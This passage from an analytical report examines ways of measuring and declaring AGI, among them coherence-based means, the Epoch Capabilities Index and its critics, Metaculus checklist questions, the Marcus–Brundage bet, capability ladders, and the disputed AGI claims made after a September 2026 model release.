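Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and that an arithmetic mean hides failures that would hold back the whole system. Fourati calculates the generalized mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. GPT-5 scores 24 percent on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7 percent, compared with arithmetic means of 58 and 27 percent in the same paper. The 58 comes from a slightly different total for GPT-5.

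The measure depends heavily on the lowest scores. Fourati simulates a future model identical to GPT-5 except that its memory storage score is 30 instead of 0. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but Fourati's formula would give it about 54, more than double GPT-5's result.

The 24 percent also depends on how zeros are handled. The stricter means fall to zero when any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If the floor were 1 percent instead, GPT-5 would score about 36 percent. No existing memory test can measure the difference between 1 percent and a millionth of a percent, especially on a checklist that awards only whole points, so the result is much less precise than it looks.

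Fourati points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. Similarly, GPT-4's 7 is close to the 6 percent it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning questions. This is weak support for the lower figures, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and a comparison with easier benchmarks would have favored the higher figures.

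*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst test result. To reach a given level of autonomy, the system has to meet a threshold in every family. This guards against narrow tricks, but adding a test to a family can only lower a system's score or leave it unchanged. Evaluators therefore cannot fairly compare systems that took different numbers of tests, and one faulty test could hold every system back. The paper is theoretical and grades no actual systems. Fourati considers taking the lowest score impractical because the overall score changes only when the weakest ability improves, so it would miss most progress.

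### Weighting the abilities and testing whether they last

Weighting all abilities equally is also a choice, and Reynolds proposes giving more weight to those that are central to intelligence. An ability is more central the more closely it correlates with the g factor in people and the more other abilities depend on it. The evidence from people would count for between 60 and 90 percent of each weight, and evaluators would report how the total changes over that range. In Reynolds's example, reasoning gets 14 percent, knowledge and mathematics get 13 each, working memory gets 12, reading and writing combined get 12, vision and hearing get 8 each, storing and retrieving long-term memories get 7 each, and speed gets 6.

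These weights reduce memory storage from 10 points to 7 and give the most weight to several of the areas where GPT-5 is strongest, so its total rises from 57 to about 64. That is odd, because Reynolds objects to equal weighting on the grounds that a system unable to retain anything loses no more than one that is merely slow. The weights probably have this effect because they come mostly from studies of people. Hardly anyone in those studies lacked memory storage entirely, so the studies could not show how much other abilities depend on it. Reynolds calls the numbers illustrative and wants to revise them using experiments on AI, in which researchers would weaken or strengthen one ability and measure the effect on the others. Even then, a missing ability could never lower the total by more than its weight, because the total would still be an arithmetic mean.

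Reynolds's other proposal deals with memory more directly, by testing whether abilities last. Suppose a model scores 70 percent on reasoning problems today and 30 percent on similar ones tomorrow, in a new session. A single round of testing would record only the 70. Reynolds would add three measures:

- whether the system retains, across sessions, what testers have taught it
- whether it makes fewer mistakes when it can review its work and try again
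- whether its profile keeps its shape when testers add delays or take away tools

The third is based on the correlation between the system's scores before and after the change. It could mislead if reported alone, because the correlation would be perfect even if all ten scores fell by half. The first overlaps with the memory-storage tests in *A Definition of AGI*.

### Putting different tests on one scale

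Averages are little help over longer periods, because few models have taken the same tests. An early language model would score zero on today's hardest mathematics benchmarks, and nobody bothers to give a leading model the easy tests of 2019. Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, which was developed for educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two:

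P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two more raise it to 88 percent.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its equation is

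score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Solving for capability gives C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α. Suppose two models take a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first scores 88 percent. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, its capability is about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. The second scores 27 percent, and since ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, its capability is about 1 unit below. The gap between the models is about 3 units. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.5, the same two scores would mean a gap of about 6, because a shallower slope requires a larger difference in capability to produce the same difference in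 score.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the current scale. The machine-learning benchmark WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but worse at separating those far above or below it.

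Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scores 27 percent on an easy benchmark, and a middle model scores 88 percent on it but 27 percent on a hard benchmark. The newest model has been tested only on the hard benchmark and scores 88 percent. If both slopes are 1, the middle model is 3 units above the old one and the newest is 3 units above the middle one, so the newest is 6 units above the old one. The hard benchmark must also be 3 units more difficult than the easy one, since the middle model is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one.

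In practice there are many such links, and they don't agree exactly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing those scores. The model uses no information about release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in the results over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the equation.

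The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, since only the differences matter. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable, just as 30 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 15.

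The current version also gives each model a range of plausible values. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of its level. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 (90 percent interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the order of these two models is uncertain.

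The best score has risen from 122, for GPT-4 in March 2023, to a record of 174, according to Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data. By the equation, a model at 174 should score about 91 percent on WeirdML and over 99 percent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI puts the increase at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Among non-reasoning models, the rate is 6 points a year.

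Another weakness is that the index treats each benchmark as one long question. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect count it twice, even though no models had answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues used whole benchmarks because results on individual questions are often unavailable. They also think the method tends to overstate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model still scores close to zero.

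### The general factor in model scores

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They do, though researchers have disagreed about how many factors are needed to describe the pattern. David Ilić found one general factor across language models in 2023, and again in later work with the psychologist Gilles Gignac. An earlier 2023 study led by Burnell found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. These results come from models that are now long out of date.

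Epoch later ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmarks along which models differ most, then the next most important one. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly the general capability that the ECI measures. The second was strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models that Epoch's Greg Burnham named "Claudiness".

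The same pattern appears in the errors of Ho and colleagues' equation. Given only a model's capability number, the equation accounts for 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. But Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than it predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch warns in the index's FAQ that a specialized model can get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

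*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared how well different arrangements of hidden factors explain the answers of over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. The best overall combined one general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark. On answers held back from the analysis, it scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a single general factor scored 0.90. A more flexible arrangement, in which the benchmark factors could also be correlated, fitted the original correlations slightly better but scored only 0.77 on the held-back answers, a sign that it had fitted noise.

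These scores share a general factor, but each benchmark also measures something of its own. Hardy and colleagues found that some questions remained related even after controlling for all these factors. Two questions that share a format or a trick can amount to the same evidence counted twice. Who submitted a model, along with related differences in documentation and training, accounted for about 9 percent of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Small differences on a leaderboard may therefore have little to do with capability.

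The correlations do not establish that machines have something like human g, because they could have a simpler cause. Bigger models trained on more data tend to do better at most things. Hardy and colleagues link about 40 percent of the variation in scores to model size, and they found a very stable relationship between size and the general factor. A company that spends more on training could raise scores on a dozen quite separate skills at once. Many of the 4,000 models are also modified copies of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately built models would.

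The general factor also reflects only differences between models. As with factor analysis of people, an ability that every model lacked would not show up in it, so GPT-5 could score high despite the zero in its profile. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, adds that a common factor works because the members of a group resemble one another. Lewis expects the signal would be much weaker if people took AI benchmarks or models took human intelligence tests.

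### Whether the gaps between scores mean anything

If one student gets six answers out of ten right on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics. But few people would say that this student is 50 percent better, or that the gap is twice as large as the one between four and three. Gregory Lewis applies the same reasoning to AI. In his view, the ECI can rank models but can't provide a scale on which equal steps always mean equal amounts of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. People need such a scale to say that progress is speeding up, or that one release was a bigger advance than another.

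Epoch AI's *FAQ* cautiously makes the opposite claim, that the scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Other quantities don't have to rise linearly with ECI. When the index came out, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, so a straight line on an ECI chart would be an exponential curve on a chart of task length. Lewis regards the two charts as the same picture with different vertical axes, and sees no way to tell which axis is right.

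The problem begins with the link function, the curve that converts differences in capability into scores. In the example above, the step from 27 to 50 percent counted as 1 unit and the step from 27 to 88 percent as 3, but only because the curve was logistic. On that curve, gains from 50 to 73 percent and from 88 to 95 percent are about equal. If scores rose in a straight line until they reached 100, the first gain would be more than three times the second. Ho and colleagues tried both curves, but the fits were too close to show which was right. The logistic curve explained 86.4 percent of the variation in scores, and the straight line explained 86.8 percent.

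The equation also assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifts and stretches, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, someone could stretch one part of the capability scale and bend each benchmark's curve to match without changing any predicted score, so the scores would determine only the order of the models.

Slopes cause a related difficulty. In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, which gives "one unit" a reasonable meaning. The ECI allows different slopes because benchmarks have them. Ten more points multiply the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, so ten points have no such fixed meaning. Lewis argues that if researchers collected benchmarks with equal slopes, they would have a proper scale of how well models answer benchmark questions. They would still not know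 how that relates to being good at mathematics or anything else.

Lewis worries more about the choice of benchmarks. People design new tests to separate the models of the day, so the set of tests changes as the models do. Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterward, and noted that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Lewis observes that it also roughly coincided with the release of many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strong. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The apparent acceleration might therefore come partly from a change in what "general capability" included.

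Epoch also looked for the acceleration in other measures, and found it in time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML. Lewis thinks this pattern fits the alternative explanation, since WeirdML is a single unchanging benchmark with a shallow slope, but concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, the equation may correctly account for this, and the models may really have improved faster. There is also some statistical reason for caution. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

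Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, although many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggested that the releases in between made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the sizes of the gaps were artifacts of the method, so they didn't have to match people's impressions.

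Education researchers have long struggled to put scores from different tests on one scale. When they link tests for different school years, the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older, depending on the method. This happens even with hundreds of questions and thousands of students, while the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

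The combined score also depends on which benchmarks count for a given model. As Lewis understands it, the ECI leaves out image benchmarks when it scores a model that can't process images. *A Definition of AGI* instead gave GPT-4 zeros for sight and sound. Both approaches are defensible, since leaving the tests out shows how capable the model is at what it can attempt, while the zeros show how much it can't attempt.

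### What survives the objection

The best reply to Lewis is that rankings and broad trends stay much the same under most of these choices. Ho and colleagues refitted their equation 100 times, each time leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks. The median yearly rate of improvement was 0.54 on their original scale, close to the 0.55 they got with all the benchmarks, and 95 percent of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing which benchmark defined the zero also made little difference. Lewis accepts part of this. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks, so a chart that ignored the gaps between scores would look much the same, and the choice of link function mostly affects the fine detail.

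The reply is weaker against the worry about benchmarks. Random selections from one collection share any bias in the whole collection, and Ho and colleagues say theirs probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. A better test would use a collection others had chosen for other purposes. The correlation with rank is also less reassuring than it sounds, because rank is a poor measure of speed. Lewis imagines a company that has a much better model ready. Releasing it in one go would raise the top rank by one, while releasing a hundred small upgrades on the way would raise it by a hundred over the same period, even though the technology would end up equally advanced.

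How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim that the best models of late 2026 are more capable than GPT-4 across these benchmarks is very secure, since no reasonable curve or selection of benchmarks would reverse it. Comparisons between very unequal gaps are also fairly safe. Lewis allows that people can often tell a large difference from a small one without an exact scale, and the 52-point gap between GPT-4 and the current record is plainly bigger than a 2-point gap between neighboring releases. The claim that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024 is much less secure, because it compares two gaps of similar size measured with partly different tests.

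Forecasters can avoid some of the difficulty by predicting benchmark scores instead of capability. A prediction that a model will reach 80 percent on a particular benchmark by a certain month can be checked, whatever the units of the capability scale. But a forecaster who makes that prediction by extending a straight line in ECI points still relies on the units. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so straight-line forecasts made on the two scales differ more the longer the forecast.

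The index can't measure the distance to AGI, even if its units are sound, because it has no maximum and no point on it corresponds to human ability. *A Definition of AGI* sets an endpoint at 100 percent, but its total depends heavily on how the scores are averaged.

Lewis does not rule out a better scale eventually. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed with each other, and scientists arrived at a real temperature scale only by improving their theories and instruments in turn. For now, Lewis recommends arguing about specific questions with specific evidence. If the question is whether AI makes cyberattacks worse, for example, the evidence could include security incidents and insurance premiums. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends identifying important milestones and tracking them directly instead of collapsing them into a number, and showing how much models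 have improved by putting samples of their work side by side.

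## Milestone checklists with a pass mark

People can decide whether AGI has arrived by listing tasks and stating in advance how many of them an AI system has to complete. Each task gets only a yes or a no, so the list needs no weights or unit of capability. The verdict depends on the wording of the tasks, and any forecast depends on how the chances of completing each task combine.

### Metaculus's two questions

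The forecasting website Metaculus has run two questions of this kind since 2020. The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for one system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the reader works out what a pronoun refers to
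- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be unified, so it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or name the objects it sees during the game. This rules out four separate programs in one package, but a developer could still satisfy the list by training a single network on the four tasks, even if that network could do little else.

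The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves a copy of its terms from March 2026. A unified system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when given written instructions and suitable robotic hardware
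- average at least 90 percent on a large set of exam questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt

One good demonstration is enough for the conversation and one for the model car. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a Turing test was well designed.

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, and their median dates have moved a lot. In 2022 the median for the stricter question was mid-2057, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A year later it was 2031. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost (2023) of that article gives January 2026 for the weakly general question, about 25 years earlier than forecasters had expected in early 2020. By February 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first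 weakly general AI system be devised* was later, at October 2027.

| Where and when the forecast appeared | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder and Lifeboat Foundation, 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Metaculus, by February 2025 | October 2027 | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, August to October 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| Metaculus, about June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
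| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The medians don't show how wide the disagreement is. In the latest forecast for general AI, the middle half of the probability falls between March 2028 and October 2036.

In the column for weakly general AI, the expected date moved more than two years later between 2023 and mid-2026, even though AI systems improved enormously over that period. The checklist itself is probably part of the reason. General pessimism doesn't fully explain the shift. FutureSearch, which tracks AGI forecasts, found that the Metaculus community moved its dates later between 2025 and 2026, but that every individual forecaster it followed who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

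### Why one item can hold up a whole list

Suppose a list has four items, and AI has an 80 percent chance of meeting each by 2030. If the items are independent, so that meeting one doesn't change the chances of meeting the others, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. If all four depend on the same advance, so that AI meets either all of them or none, the chance is 80 percent. It could be as low as 20 percent if no two items ever failed together. A forecaster who is confident about every item still has to judge how the items are related before estimating the chance of meeting the whole list.

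Most items are somewhat related, since scores on different tests tend to rise together. Assembling the model car is probably the exception on the stricter Metaculus list, because it depends on robot hands as well as software. A system could be far ahead on conversation, exams and programming without being much closer to assembling the car.

AI completes a checklist only when it has met every item, so the slowest item sets the date. If AI meets three items in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and the fourth in 2032, it completes the list in 2032, however quickly it met the other three. Even when no item is expected to take longer than the rest, the full list is likely to be completed later than a typical item. If AI has a 50 percent chance of meeting each of four independent items by 2030, it has only a 6 percent chance of meeting all four by then. For an even chance of meeting all four, the chance for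 each item would have to be 84 percent.

The weakly general question appears to have one unmet item left, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a February 2026 post in which Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counts the other three as met, the Turing test item by GPT-4.5, the Winograd item by GPT-3 and the SAT item by GPT-4. The question requires one model to meet every item, though later models could presumably do all three of these. Companies have little commercial reason to find out whether a leading model can learn a 1980s game in under 100 hours. The question may therefore be open because AI can't do the task or because nobody has seriously tried, so a forecaster has to predict developers' interest as well as their systems' ability.

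The wording of an item can also prevent a list from being completed. Companies train language models on large parts of the web, where old SAT papers are easy to find, and they seldom disclose exactly what they used. It may therefore be impossible to show that a model saw fewer than ten exams, however good it is at mathematics. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so Metaculus's administrators have had to interpret that item from transcripts of past contests.

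### The Marcus-Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out a bet on ten tasks between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Both agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

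Four of the tasks are ones they might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, laugh at the right moments, and summarize it without spoilers or invented details
- read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text
- write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times*, without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it

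Two call for expert skill:

- write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from talking with a non-expert

The other four are at the limit of what the best people can do:

- write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
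- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

For the books, screenplays and discoveries, the AI has to work with little or no human involvement.

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on robot hardware. Because nobody may attempt some of the tasks, a panel of judges decides whether each one is technically feasible with modest resources, roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no existing system has done it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. These terms make it less likely that an accident of wording will decide the bet, but they leave a great deal to the judges, who have to decide what "Pulitzer-caliber" means.

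Marcus and Brundage later softened the item on proofs after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. A proof may rely on many earlier results that nobody has yet put into computer-readable form, so the AI now has to convert only proofs that build on existing formal libraries or need a limited amount of further reading. It must succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

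Allowing two misses makes the checklist much easier to pass. If AI had an independent 80 percent chance at each of ten tasks, it would complete all ten only 11 percent of the time but at least eight of them 68 percent of the time. But a system that does every ordinary and expert task has completed only six. It needs two more from the hardest group, and even if one is proofs, the other must be a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay, or a Nobel-caliber discovery. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if AI matched a well-educated adult in every respect.

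Soon after the bet began, forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning, though only 54 took part, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, according to a post quoted in the online discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. But 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release* reports that Marcus credited Astra with one or two of the tasks.

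Zero looks too low for mathematics. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed an internal model's proof on the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, Astra then formalized and verified the proof. This is strong evidence that the item on proofs is achievable, although it requires 20 proofs from different fields and the judges might want to know how much people helped. The bet runs for another year, and the books and screenplays may well be the hard part for Brundage.

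### Ladders of levels

A single pass mark does not measure partial progress, so several organizations have published scales with multiple levels instead.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) classifies AI systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" requires reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" outperforming all humans. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The best chess programs are superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot that attempts almost any question can be general and still only Emerging. Aguilera Briones notes that the framework placed leading language models at Emerging, and that on evidence from 2024 and 2025 no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level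 closest to what most people had meant by AGI. That evidence is too old to classify systems from late 2026.

To reach a general level, a system has to meet that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework doesn't fix the list of tasks. Suppose evaluators choose 100 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 60. The system is Competent if "most" means more than half, but Emerging if "most" means four-fifths. Even with the more-than-half threshold, evaluators would lower its rating to Emerging if they replaced 20 of the tasks it passes with 20 that it fails.

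OpenAI's ladder has five levels, which TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) sums up as a range from chatbots to full AGI. Above the chatbots are "reasoners", which solve problems at a human level, then "agents", which act on a user's behalf, "innovators", which help with invention, and "organizations", which can do the work of a whole organization. These are short descriptions with no tests or thresholds. They also assume that AI will reach the levels in order, which it may not. Astra got nearly everything right on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, a skill that seems to belong with the innovators, but AGI Society lists its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, as 72.6 percent. Someone could reasonably class it as either an agent or an innovator.

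The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels with written descriptions, and the fifth corresponds to the full range of human ability. Experts compare the descriptions with published evidence and choose the level that fits best. They placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Each scale is rated separately, so a low rating for manipulation of objects does not lower the rating for language. The OECD sets no overall pass mark, so anyone using the indicators to judge whether AGI has been reached has to decide whether it requires level 5 on all nine scales.

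The names of a ladder's levels matter more than they should. The lowest general level in DeepMind's grid that involves any AI is called "Emerging AGI", so a writer could truthfully call a 2023 chatbot AGI of a sort. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* does something similar with its own ladder. In August 2025, the consultancy had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. In September 2026, it announced that Astra had reached "competent AGI", the first of four stages. Yet it judged Astra just barely over the threshold on two of the three abilities and called collaboration "the thin leg". The first stage also requires effective action only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general".

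### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Three days later, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

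Neither statement included a pass mark. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) suggests Brockman was referring to OpenAI's phrase about systems generally smarter than humans, but that phrase sets no threshold. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), Bauschard reads Brockman's words as a historical claim that an era has begun, which is harder to disprove than a claim that a system passed a test.

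Huang had been more specific in March 2026, when he claimed AGI on a podcast and described it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. People could at least check that, but Roytburg (2026) observes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang didn't repeat that description in September. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, said that Astra building such a company is hypothetical until someone does it. Huang also had a financial interest in the answer, because NVIDIA sold the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to want a test chosen by someone else.

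The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. These include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain, the "coffee test" of making coffee in an unfamiliar house, and Nils Nilsson's proposal that a machine should hold down ordinary jobs. Many of the comparisons were inconclusive. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other abilities. The society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. A different model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof is little evidence about whether Astra itself is AGI. The Metaculus questions rule out such combinations by requiring a unified system.

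Astra's strongest evidence of AGI was its performance on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that AGI had been achieved, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence.

### Whether critics move the goalposts

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, and pointed to the ten tasks in the bet. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires the versatility of a well-educated adult, and then turned to a list with several items that look more like superintelligence.

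Marcus and Brundage published their list in December 2024, ten months before *A Definition of AGI* and nearly two years before Astra, so Marcus did not invent a harder test after seeing the results. Forrester is right, though, that the list is too hard for the purpose. Almost no well-educated adult could win a Nobel Prize or write an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Completing eight of the tasks would be good evidence of AGI, as both men agreed, but falling short is poor evidence against it. The ten-ability list would be a fairer standard for an ordinary adult, but nobody has published Astra's score on it.

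Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI have weakened the term. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that companies and commentators later redefined it as high benchmark scores or the ability to do paid work. They have a point about benchmarks, but their history is less convincing about work, since Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper already described AGI partly as a substitute for human workers.

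Standards have moved in some cases. Metaculus originally titled its weakly general question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so in 2020 the four tasks that now count as "weakly general" counted as AGI. For decades, people also considered the Turing test nearly impossible for a machine to pass, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, but hardly anyone now treats a convincing chat as proof of general intelligence.

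Defenders of these changes reply that when a machine passes a test, the result can reveal what the test failed to measure. GPT-4, for example, reached the SAT threshold in 2023, by Mollick's count, but *A Definition of AGI* gave it zero for on-the-spot reasoning and zero for storing new memories. A student who does well in the mathematics exam can almost certainly remember last week's lesson, so the people who chose that item had no need to ask about memory. They could hardly have known that machines would need a separate memory test until one passed the exam without being able to remember, so revising the list was a reasonable response to new evidence.

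The same reply can also excuse any refusal to concede, because if every test that AI passes turns out to have been the wrong one, no result could ever count as AGI. A critic can avoid this by naming the missing ability and proposing a way to test it. The economist Basil Halperin, who told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but Halperin had to supervise it for three hours. Halperin's example shows a real gap, the inability to finish a dull job unattended, and anyone can repeat the test. But GPT-5.6 is older than Astra, so the result doesn't show that Astra has the same weakness.

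ARC Prize's conduct is a borderline case of moving the goalposts. In April 2026, when top models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented the benchmark as an alarm for AGI. Less than six months later, Astra had nearly solved it with OpenAI's harness, and the foundation declined to say that AGI had come. In April, however, François Chollet had said only that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress toward AGI, which is a weaker claim than the headline. Knoop has since said that he thinks AI still lacks the ability to invent new concepts and research programs, and Bauschard reports that the next version of the test will focus on it. The foundation would be easier to hold accountable if it also stated, before any system takes that test, what score would change its mind about whether AGI has arrived.

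## Extrapolating scores to a date

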